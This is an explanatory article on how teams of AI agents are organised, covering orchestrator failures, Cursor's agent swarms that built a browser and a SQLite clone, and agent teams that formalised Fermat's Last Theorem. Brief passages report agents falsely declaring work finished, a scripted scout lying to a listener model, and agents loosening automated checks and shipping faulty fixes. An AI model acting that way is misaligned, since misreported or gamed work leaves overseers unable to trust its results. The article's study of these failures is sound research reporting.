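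For other jobs, a single agent is the simpler choice. In *Building agents* (2026), Anthropic advises developers to consider folding subagents back into the main agent. Cornelißen's German article about this advice, *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), describes company systems that look like organisation charts. An orchestrator sits above separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns, each from a different department. Over time, departments build subagents that overlap, and nobody is clearly responsible for them.

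Anthropic suggests using one agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. To handle a return, it would load the instructions for returns, and if the return also affected an invoice, it could load the instructions for invoices too. It would still have all the details of the customer's case in its context, whereas a subagent for invoices would get only what the orchestrator passed on. Loading material on demand also keeps the context fairly short, which is one of the main reasons for using subagents.

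The October advice helps less when an agent has to search hundreds of files for one fact. Anthropic's April 2026 guidance recommends subagents for side tasks like this, such as finding out how an existing service handles logins. So the October advice narrows the case for subagents without eliminating it.

There is little published evidence for the change. Cornelißen reports that one unnamed customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system, and Anthropic says that quality often improved and costs fell. These claims are plausible because Kim and colleagues' experiment found that an orchestrator didn't help with some tasks, including office tasks. They are also somewhat more credible because Anthropic charges by the token and would earn more, at least at first, if its customers kept their extra agents.

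### Faults that get through

Even a well-divided job can go wrong while the agents carry it out. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduced five kinds of fault to see which ones a team could recover from. They chose the faults from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues first published in 2025. MAST draws on more than 1,600 logs of multi-agent systems and lists 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Most of the logs come from older models, so they are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it goes wrong now.

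The main experiment used a chain of calculations in which each stage needed the answer from an earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the chain 30 times with each of five faults. When a calculation tool failed, the model did the arithmetic itself and reached the right final answer every time. When an instruction left the operation unclear, it guessed correctly in 30% of attempts. It never recovered from the other three faults, which were corrupted information in its context, conflicting results from other agents, and acting too early.

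A broken tool usually returns an error message, so the agent has a reason to try another method, but a wrong number comes with no such warning. If the second stage receives 42 instead of 24, it can do its own sum correctly and still pass on a wrong answer. Retrying with the same bad input gives the same bad result, and in the experiment automatic retries only delayed the discovery of the error.

Errors spread to more stages in longer chains. A fault in the first of three stages corrupted 0.9 later stages on average, and a fault in the first of seven corrupted 4.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of this increase is unavoidable, because a longer chain has more stages after the first. In real work, errors are often less likely to spread because an agent can spot an implausible figure. For example, an agent writing about household rubbish charges might notice that a yearly fee of €90,000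 is far too high.

The researchers also presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four departments, to check that the pattern wasn't limited to sums. Recovery from a broken tool fell to 70%, and recovery from an unclear instruction rose to 40%. The other three faults still spoiled every attempt. Using a stronger or weaker Claude model on the original sums made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting results 10% of the time and never from the other two hidden faults. This is a small, artificial test, but it gives a reason to doubt that better models alone will solve the problem, because even a good reasoner needs some sign that its information is wrong.

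When Chen and colleagues gave the system a trusted record of the correct earlier results, it contained more of the damage. Further tests showed that most of the improvement came from the record itself and little from the model's ability to spot errors. Many companies have no such record, and their tests may not help. Cornelißen describes departments that each test their own subagent while nobody measures the final result, so every subagent can pass its tests even though the customer gets the wrong refund.

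Teams can also lose a correct answer that one of their members has found. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that used a set of difficult science questions. At least one agent had the right answer to 95.5% of the questions, but the combined system answered only 87.4% correctly.

Handing work over doesn't always lose information. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use a fact they had established earlier and now needed. Isolated agents failed in 24.1% of cases, single agents in 15.8% to 25.2%, and teams with an orchestrator in only 8.3%. The tasks were short, though, so the subagents had to condense far less than they would in a long research job.

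### What an orchestrator can learn from reports

An orchestrator relies almost entirely on what its subagents send back. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* that the orchestrator is the weakest point of the design. They examined failures in four systems, for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, and judged by hand whether the orchestrator or a subagent was at fault. On average, they blamed the orchestrator for 67.7% of failures. The share was highest in document retrieval, at 79.0%, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Orchestrators also lost track of what the team had already done, so they repeated steps or stopped too soon.

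The orchestrator in this analysis was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact share may not apply to current systems. It is also hard to tell which agent caused a failure. An orchestrator often notices a subagent's mistake and changes the plan to deal with it. If the new plan fails, it is logged as a planning failure, even though the subagent made the original mistake. Zhu and colleagues say this partly explains the high figure.

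A second experiment suggests that much trouble starts in the reports. The researchers used entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, to measure how uncertain an orchestrator was about which of seven subagents to call next, where pᵢ is the probability that it calls subagent i. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and about 2.8 when all seven are equally likely. They described how entropy changed over time with a formula that combines two effects: a swing that dies away as the team solves the task, and a slow rise as reports fill the context.

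When the researchers replaced the subagents' reports with correct ones, the size of the swing fell from 3.16 to 0.49, which suggests that bad reports cause much of an orchestrator's indecision. A close fit between the formula and the data is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because the formula has six adjustable parameters and the main analysis covered only six steps.

The same study found that more thinking could make an orchestrator worse. As an orchestrator, GPT-5 got 30.2% of its steps right on a low effort setting and 25.1% on a high one, and the low setting used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model's long reasoning crowds out the instructions and reports in its context. If so, a model that is excellent at solving problems alone can still be a poor choice to run a team.

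Kim and colleagues also have evidence that the quality of reports matters. They tested teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research. For all three companies, teams with strong subagents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. Anthropic's Research system did the opposite and put the stronger model in charge. This evidence comes from only one kind of task, in which success depends heavily on finding the right page.

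A subagent can also send back false but plausible information, perhaps because it has read a misleading website. Anthropic tested how well a model copes with an unreliable source. The model acted as a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts reported on conditions there, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said.

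As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while the newer Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the best strategy, which was to ignore a scout once two others had contradicted it. However, Khatua and colleagues think their programming agents may have failed partly because they trusted too little, since models learn in training to doubt claims they can't verify, including a partner's claims about work they can't see. Groups can also ignore a fact that only one member knows. An orchestrator has to decide which reports to believe, and a general rule to trust more or less will get some of them wrong.

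The listener could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped. A well-organised team has very little overlap, since good briefs stop subagents from doing the same work twice. In the comparison of rubbish charges, only one subagent looks at Seoul, so a false figure for Seoul contradicts nothing else the orchestrator receives. The orchestrator could ask the Toronto subagent to look up Seoul's fee as well, which would take more compute but provide a second figure. If the two figures differed, the orchestrator would have reason to investigate. If they matched, both could still be wrong, since copies of one model can make correlated errors.

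## What went wrong when hundreds of agents wrote one program?

Pairs of agents did badly in CooperBench when both had to change the same code. Cursor, the code-editor company, had hundreds of agents write a single program together, first a web browser in January 2026 and then a database engine in July. Cursor engineer Wilson Lin described their failures in unusual detail.

Cursor sells the kind of system it was testing. Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* describes a product launched in September 2026 that lets an engineer direct a fleet of agents through one coordinator. Cursor also has an interest in two of the models it tested in July. Composer 2.5 is its own, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor has little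 reason to invent failures, but the failures of its old system make the new one look better.

### Twenty agents and one shared file

The browser began as a job for one agent, which lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then tried a flat team. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. The harness used a lock so that only one agent could write to the file at a time.

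Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some held it too long or forgot to release it. Others crashed while holding it, or changed the file without taking it. The engineers then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided hard tasks. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

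An independent project had similar trouble with locks. In February 2026, the programmer kiankyars (2026) had six agents, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build a small database engine as a flat team. Of their 154 commits, or saved sets of changes, 84 only claimed tasks, released them or cleared abandoned locks. The agents still produced about 19,000 lines of code that could run simple queries. Kiankyars credits frequent tests and firm boundaries between the program's parts.

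Flat teams can do better when the tasks are small and separate. Jiang and Lysenko (2026), in *Instant Software Factories*, studied about 30 agents that maintained an existing security tool with no orchestrator. Each agent started on a schedule, read a shared board that listed problems and proposed changes, did one limited task and stopped. The number of changes accepted per day rose from 2.2 to about 35, though the team was also adding agents and revising their instructions during that time. People still approved nearly every change. Jiang and Lysenko expect that tightly connected work, which would include building a new browser, may need planners.

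### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's next design gave the agents separate roles. A planner set out the work, an executor took charge of getting it done, and workers carried out the tasks. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems because one agent was now responsible for the whole result and the workers could focus on their own tasks.

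It was also rigid. Each cycle took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan was hard to change when problems came up. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an attempt to fix this by merging the planner into the executor. The combined agent had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when to stop. It began to pause at random, stopped launching workers, wrote code itself and declared the job complete too early. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once.

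In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole job but writes no code. It hands any large enough part of the job to a subplanner, which can start subplanners of its own. Each worker has its own copy of the program and doesn't communicate with other agents while it works. When it finishes, it sends its planner one report on the work it did, any doubts it has, and any departures from the plan. Planners can revise their plans as these reports arrive, without waiting for the slowest worker. Lin's January account still includes a judge at the end of each cycle, but he later wrote that the engineers had removed it for simplicity.

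They also removed the integrator, an agent that had checked and combined the work of hundreds of workers, and let the workers merge their own changes. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each commit.

Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole system, and many agents would abandon their own tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix it. Lin reports that once small errors were allowed through, other agents soon fixed them and the error rate stayed steady, although he recommends a final clean-up before any release.

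### What a million lines of code were worth

The browser agents ran for about a week without human help and wrote more than a million lines. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that at the peak about 2,000 agents were running across several machines. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, because an agent had switched it off while others were still building that feature. Another agent needed JavaScript for its own task, so it had brought in an existing engine and planned to replace it later. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

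Later that month, a programmer irritated by the publicity spent three days directing a single agent to build a browser. The result, described by Willison in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), had 20,000 lines of code, against about 1.6 million in Cursor's. It could also display web pages. Both browsers were written in Rust, and the smaller one used no outside Rust libraries. It was more basic, and a person directed the agent throughout, so the comparison isn't an even one. Still, it makes it hard to treat the amount of code as a measure of progress.

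### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

For its July experiment, Cursor chose a task it could score. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the agents had to rebuild SQLite, a database engine that stores data and answers queries about it, in Rust from its 835-page manual. They had no internet access and couldn't see SQLite's source code, its tests or the finished program.

Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of queries with known answers. The agents didn't know this test existed, so they couldn't write code just to pass it. Engineers reviewed the code afterwards for cheating and for parts the agents had neglected.

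Lin tested four model setups. GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work in one, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 did the planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. Lin ran each setup in Cursor's old harness and in a new one, with the same time limit.

The new harness scored higher with every mix. After four hours, its runs got 73% to 85% of the queries right, compared with 11% to 77% for the old harness. All four new runs later reached 100%. The old harness also reached 100% with Fable 5 as planner and 97% with Opus 4.8, so bad organisation didn't always prevent a good final score.

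### Five failures and what Cursor did about them

Sometimes two planners, unaware of each other, built the same part of the database in different ways. In response, Cursor instructed planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and to check that no two branches of the work would have to settle the same question.

Other planners knew about each other and kept undoing each other's changes. Software that combines edits can't determine which of two designs is right, so Cursor had the agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that relied on a decision included a reference to the document, and the compiler checked that reference. When two planners unknowingly recorded contradictory decisions, another agent reconciled the documents, and the new decision reached the affected code through the references.

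Workers ran into merge conflicts when two of them changed the same piece of code. To resolve a conflict properly, a worker had to understand what the other was trying to do. Instead, it overwrote the other's change or gave up its own. The new harness uses a neutral agent to settle the conflict. This restores part of the integrator's job but avoids the old queue, because the neutral agent is needed only when changes conflict.

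Files that many agents edited also grew too large, because each agent added a little and none was responsible for the total size. Oversized files are slow to copy and compare, and they lead to more conflicts because so many agents need them. Workers can now flag such a file, and the harness then blocks further changes to it while another agent splits it up.

The last problem was that agents were reluctant to change the core of the program, even when it needed changing. Lin thinks models learned this caution from working on people's existing code. Cursor now allows an agent to make a focused change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that depended on the old design then fails to compile. The agents responsible for that code see the error, find the comment and adapt their work.

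Two of these fixes use the compiler to give an agent a message when it needs it. They would be hard to apply to the comparison of rubbish charges, because nothing breaks there if the Vienna subagent changes its definition of a household.

### What the old and new runs had in common

The contrast was sharpest with Grok 4.5, whose old run Cursor paused before the two-hour mark.

| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old harness | New harness |
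|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts in the whole run | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate components | 54 | 9 |

The old run made far more commits, but it also had more than one conflict for every commit, and 1,173 agents touched its most contested file. Its 54 components included three separate ones for SQL, the language users write queries in.

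Most of the drop in conflicts came from making fewer changes. If the new run kept up its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, so there could still have been nearly one conflict for every two commits. The successful Grok run averaged about eight commits a minute, but Lin says the new system can peak at around 1,000 per second, and that Cursor built its own software to track changes at that rate.

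With Fable 5 planning, both harnesses produced a database that passed the whole test, but the old harness's version had 64,305 lines of code and the new harness's had 9,908. Anyone who had to repair the larger program later would have more than six times as much code to read.

The models, the task and the time limit were the same in each pair of runs, so the difference came from how Cursor organised the agents. That is strong evidence that organisation matters, but it doesn't show which change helped, because Cursor changed the instructions, conflict handling, shared documents and reviews all at once. Lin describes only one run for each combination, and the engineers already knew that the old harness had struggled with this task. The runs also had equal time rather than the equal token budgets used in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

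How well a harness works also depends partly on the model, so a harness that suits one model may need changes for the next. Lin had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but it took emphatic wording in the instructions more literally than other models did and went into runaway spirals. Cursor had no time to adjust the instructions, so it used GPT-5.5.

### Notes for the next agent

Ants and termites coordinate by changing their surroundings, for instance by leaving trails that others follow. Biologists call this stigmergy. Cursor's design documents work in a similar way, and so does its Field Guide, a folder of notes that the agents write and maintain for one another. The harness gives every agent the guide's main page at startup. Cursor limits the guide's length but lets the agents choose what goes in it.

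The guide is for recording surprises. An agent's weights don't change while it works, so whatever surprised it will probably surprise the next copy too, unless someone writes it down. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no measurements.

Studies of similar notes are less encouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without guidance files about the program they were working on. With the files, the agents took more steps and cost more to run. Files written by a model slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither effect was statistically significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness, although it could have missed a gain smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the notes reduced unnecessary test runs.

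Those files mostly contained general advice about established programs. The Field Guide records what agents have just learned about a program that is still changing, which may be more useful. Running the new harness without the guide would help to test this.

Shared notes also help only if agents read them at the right time. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store results. Two of the agents each had half the information needed for one sum. Nobody told the agents that the others existed or that the store was shared.

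Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's results in all 50 trials when their instructions said "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without those words. Every agent had looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and almost none looked again. The Field Guide could have the same weakness, since an agent receives the guide's main page at the start and may never see a warning that another agent adds later. Cursor's compiler errors are better timed because they interrupt an agent once its work is out of date.

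### Reviewers who see different things

Mistakes build up in a long project, and later work may depend on them. Cursor therefore used several kinds of reviewer. One saw the worker's full transcript, another saw only the finished work, and a third saw only the program as a whole. Some reviewers ran on different models. Lin writes that none caught everything but that "decorrelated lenses stack", meaning that reviewers with different blind spots catch more together.

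If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Showing reviewers different material should make their misses more independent. For example, a reviewer who reads the transcript can spot a worker ignoring its instructions but may also be persuaded by the worker's mistaken reasoning, while a reviewer who sees only the code won't be influenced by that reasoning.

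Published tests suggest the benefit is hard to get. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) combined AI code reviewers by voting, averaging and more elaborate methods. The combination its developers selected only matched the best single reviewer, at 73.5% accuracy. These reviewers worked without tools, so they may have had fewer ways to differ than Cursor's. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a more hopeful result, in which picking diverse answers from several models recovered up to 95% of the gain that fully independent models would bring.

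Cursor varied both what reviewers saw and which models they ran on. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) asks whether the two kinds of variety add up but does not test it, and the question is still open. Lin suspects stacked reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the SQLite runs, but he published no count of the errors each kind of reviewer caught.

### Where the money went

Every mix eventually passed the whole test in the new harness, but the most expensive cost almost eight times as much as the cheapest. Lin gives the lowest and highest totals, and The Decoder reports the other two from Cursor's chart.

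| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. In the GPT-5.5 run they cost $9,373, while the Composer workers under Opus 4.8 cost $411. Lin argues that only a few decisions in a large job need the best model, and cheaper models can do the rest once a planner has removed the ambiguity.

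The gap between the two sets of workers seems to reflect the amount of work as well as Composer's low price. The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to price, but by its own figures the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total and the Opus mix only 2.6 billion. A cheaper planner can also make the whole run more expensive. Fable 5 used far fewer planning tokens than Opus 4.8 and cost slightly less as a planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

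None of the graded runs used a single agent, so the experiment shows that the new team was better than the old one, but not that the job needed a team. Lin thinks large teams work mainly because each agent's context stays small, and he compares their layers to the layers in firms, as explained by the economist Ronald Coase. A graded run with a single agent would have tested Lin's explanation.

### A manual and an answer key

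SQLite came with a detailed description of the finished product and millions of questions with known answers, which most large projects lack. The browser agents had official web standards to follow, but Cursor's own instructions were vaguer. Agents told to implement the standards spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. They also built an early version on a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blames the instructions for both problems, since the agents did what he had asked.

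Even a perfect score left much of SQLite's behaviour untested, because Sqllogictest only checks whether a database gives the right answers. A program could pass it and still be slow or lose data in a power cut. According to SQLite's own account of its testing, the real program had about 155,800 lines of code in 2023 and 590 times as much test code, and its developers test the core with four separate systems.

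In ordinary maintenance, agents may also help write the tests used to judge their work. The agents that Jiang and Lysenko studied filed 95% of new problem reports and wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the project's automatic checks. Seven of these loosened the checks, though people reviewed these changes. The team marked 450 problems as fixed, but at least 25 of the fixes turned out to be wrong. Other agents reported most of the faulty fixes within a day, but seven still reached users uncorrected.

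## How did 1,000 agents complete one mathematical proof?

In 2026, Anthropic twice had a team of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, first with dozens of agents and then with 1,000. Software can verify every step of a mathematical proof, which is a stricter check than testing a database engine, where millions of test queries can pass and the next one can still return a wrong answer.

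The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. He published the corrected proof in 1995. The agents' job was to formalise this published proof, which means rewriting it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

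That is much more work than it sounds. Papers written for mathematicians skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published results, but in Lean somebody has to write out every step and prove every earlier result that isn't already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise the theorem in 2024, and it looked likely to take years.

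### Losing track of the project

The first team's early attempts failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents had some success at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, adds that they duplicated work. The finished proof has 13 million lines, far more than fits in a context window, so no agent could read everything the others had written. An agent that can't find an existing lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) may well prove it again. About 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines, still came from these early attempts.

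The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab built with two collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a graph of the whole project. Each point in the graph, called a card, holds one statement and, eventually, its proof. Links connect a statement to the smaller statements that together imply it. The links never form a loop, because a theorem can't be used to prove itself.

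Suppose an agent shows that statement A follows from B and C. It posts B and C as new cards, and other agents can start on both at once. If one of them finds C too hard and splits it into D and E, the pieces ready for work are B, D and E. Once all three are proved, A is proved too. Any agent could search the graph for unproved pieces that were ready and find its next job without knowing the project's history or waiting for instructions.

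Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which Lean could check independently, so agents rarely had to edit the same file. Each statement had a description in ordinary language, which let agents search for results they could reuse. The same method works for small groups. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to run agents that formalised Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

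### What the graph couldn't show

The graph contained only the dependencies that agents had noticed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, gives an example from the fourth day. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days. Another checked the estimate and saw that the proof needed a theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which was expected to take months. The second agent found a shortcut for the particular curve at the centre of Wiles's argument, but not for the lemma as written.

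False statements were a bigger danger, since a team could spend days trying to prove one. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. The reviewers ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the statements, so they could have missed the same errors. That would have wasted time, but Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof of a false statement.

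The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a major theorem of Barry Mazur's. They finished at about 9:40 that evening. Within minutes, three agents had separately noted the change on the platform, without anyone sending them a message.

### What the researcher contributed

Tianyi Peng, one of Prove2Me's designers and an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told the agents what to do first. For example, he told them "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", referring to a geometric construction the proof needed. People also offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng therefore set priorities, which is one part of an orchestrator's job, while the agents used the graph to divide up the work.

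The agents relied on work that mathematicians had done before the run began. They followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified account of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's. They completed the proof on 17 August, the eleventh day of the run on Prove2Me, after writing about 6 billion tokens. The 11 days don't include the failed attempts.

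### One lead and 999 helpers

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second run, in which a team of 1,000 agents formalised the theorem in 28.7 hours. In February, Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) had presented a team of just 16 agents as a stress test.

The second team worked without Prove2Me. Each agent had a command line, a file editor, Lean, Mathlib and its own copy of the project. Agents submitted finished proofs to a shared version, where a grader checked them. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Unlike the locked file that slowed Cursor's flat team, a database can handle many changes at once and hold back only those that conflict, so hundreds of agents can claim different tasks without waiting for each other.

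When Anthropic earlier ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the team of 1,000, it gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine, a simulated computer with separate resources. The earlier limit of about 100 agents therefore came from the computer and is little evidence of how many agents can coordinate.

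Anthropic named one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers. It told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. These instructions don't show how much the lead directed the work. It could have planned the entire proof or mostly maintained a list of tasks. If it had dealt with the helpers one at a time, it would have had 1 minute and 43 seconds for each of them over the whole run. But it could also add hundreds of tasks to the database with one command and let helpers claim them.

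No researcher steered the team, but the harness automatically sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. That is about one every hour and a half if they were evenly spaced. Such reminders may help prevent agents from declaring a job finished far too early, as Cursor's agents sometimes had.

As safeguards, Anthropic cut the agents off from the internet, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and had a separate monitor review the team's actions.

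### How much did the extra agents help?

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's graph | A lead and a general-purpose database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional comments on priorities | None |
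| Supplied for this run | The one-line goal | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |

The second run was about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens and the team wrote them about three times as quickly, at 70 million an hour compared with 23 million. Extra agents can explain the higher hourly output, but it isn't obvious how they would reduce the total number of tokens.

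Each agent in the larger team also wrote less. Even if "dozens" meant 99, an agent in the smaller team averaged about 230,000 tokens an hour, compared with 70,000 in the larger one. The larger team's helpers probably spent more of their time waiting for a task or for Lean to check a file, although a difference in model speed could also have contributed.

The smaller total has several possible causes. The second team had a newer model, different tools and a head start. Its 60 statements were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it, which in effect divided the job into 60 parts in advance, whereas the first team had to work out its own milestones. The 47 lemmas are less than 0.2% of the roughly 29,500 theorems in the first proof, but they could still have saved a lot of work if they were hard to prove.

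The definitions may have helped even more. All the agents have to use the same ones, so the work of writing them is difficult to divide. If two groups define an object differently, neither can use the other's theorems until someone proves that the definitions are equivalent.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the proof, formalised "in 30 hours", among the models' achievements. Martin more cautiously calls the run a "toy experiment". The run shows that 1,000 agents can finish a large job with general-purpose tools and a good starting point. To find out what the extra agents contributed, Anthropic would have to give fewer agents the same model and materials.

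The totals are consistent with a good deal of duplicated work. The second team wrote roughly 1,100 tokens for every line in its final proof, and the first team about 460. Some of the difference could come from discarded attempts, or from proofs of lemmas that another helper had already finished. But agents may also have thought harder to produce shorter proofs, so the ratio doesn't measure duplication directly.

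The first run probably had hidden duplication too. Its agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform and used all but 800 of them, but those figures leave out about 533,000 small supporting lemmas in their files that didn't have cards of their own. Two agents could prove the same lemma in separate files without the graph recording it.

The second team's output would cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's launch price of $40 per million tokens written. This excludes the tokens the agents read, which Anthropic charges for separately.

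### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used an even larger team of agents to solve an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

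The agents coordinated. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these agents acted as a lead.

OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups by using Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. In TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups".

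The work on Navier–Stokes took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. The agents used about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, which suggests that most of their effort went into individual work.

Staff also made the main strategic decisions. They asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. Meanwhile, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. Partway through, they switched the agents to a better version of the model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. This team was ten times the size of Anthropic's second team,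 but people steered it much more.

It also cost far more. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million. The real cost of the internal model may differ, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives also spoke of "millions of dollars".

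A month later, OpenAI published 372 more results on open problems. Almost every one came from a single agent given a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times as many. They consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

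Difficult mathematics doesn't always need a large team. But OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and could publish whichever ones a single agent solved, so we can't infer much from those successes about whether one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes.

### Why proofs suit large teams

An agent that uses a lemma needs its exact statement but not its proof. Cursor needed shared design documents to keep its agents' assumptions compatible. In Lean, the lemma's statement serves this purpose because it is precise enough for a computer to check.

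Agents can also work out of order. Lean lets an agent put a placeholder where a proof is missing, so one agent can show that A follows from B before anyone has proved B. The team only has to make sure that no placeholders remain at the end. A programmer, by contrast, often can't test a piece of code until the parts it depends on work.

Automatic checking matters more as the number of parts grows. Suppose each of the first proof's 29,511 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, and nobody checked them. On average, about 30 would be false, and the chance that none were would be 0.999²⁹⁵¹¹, or less than one in six trillion. With Lean, an agent that makes a mistake gets an error and tries again, so the mistake doesn't spread to the agents that rely on its work.

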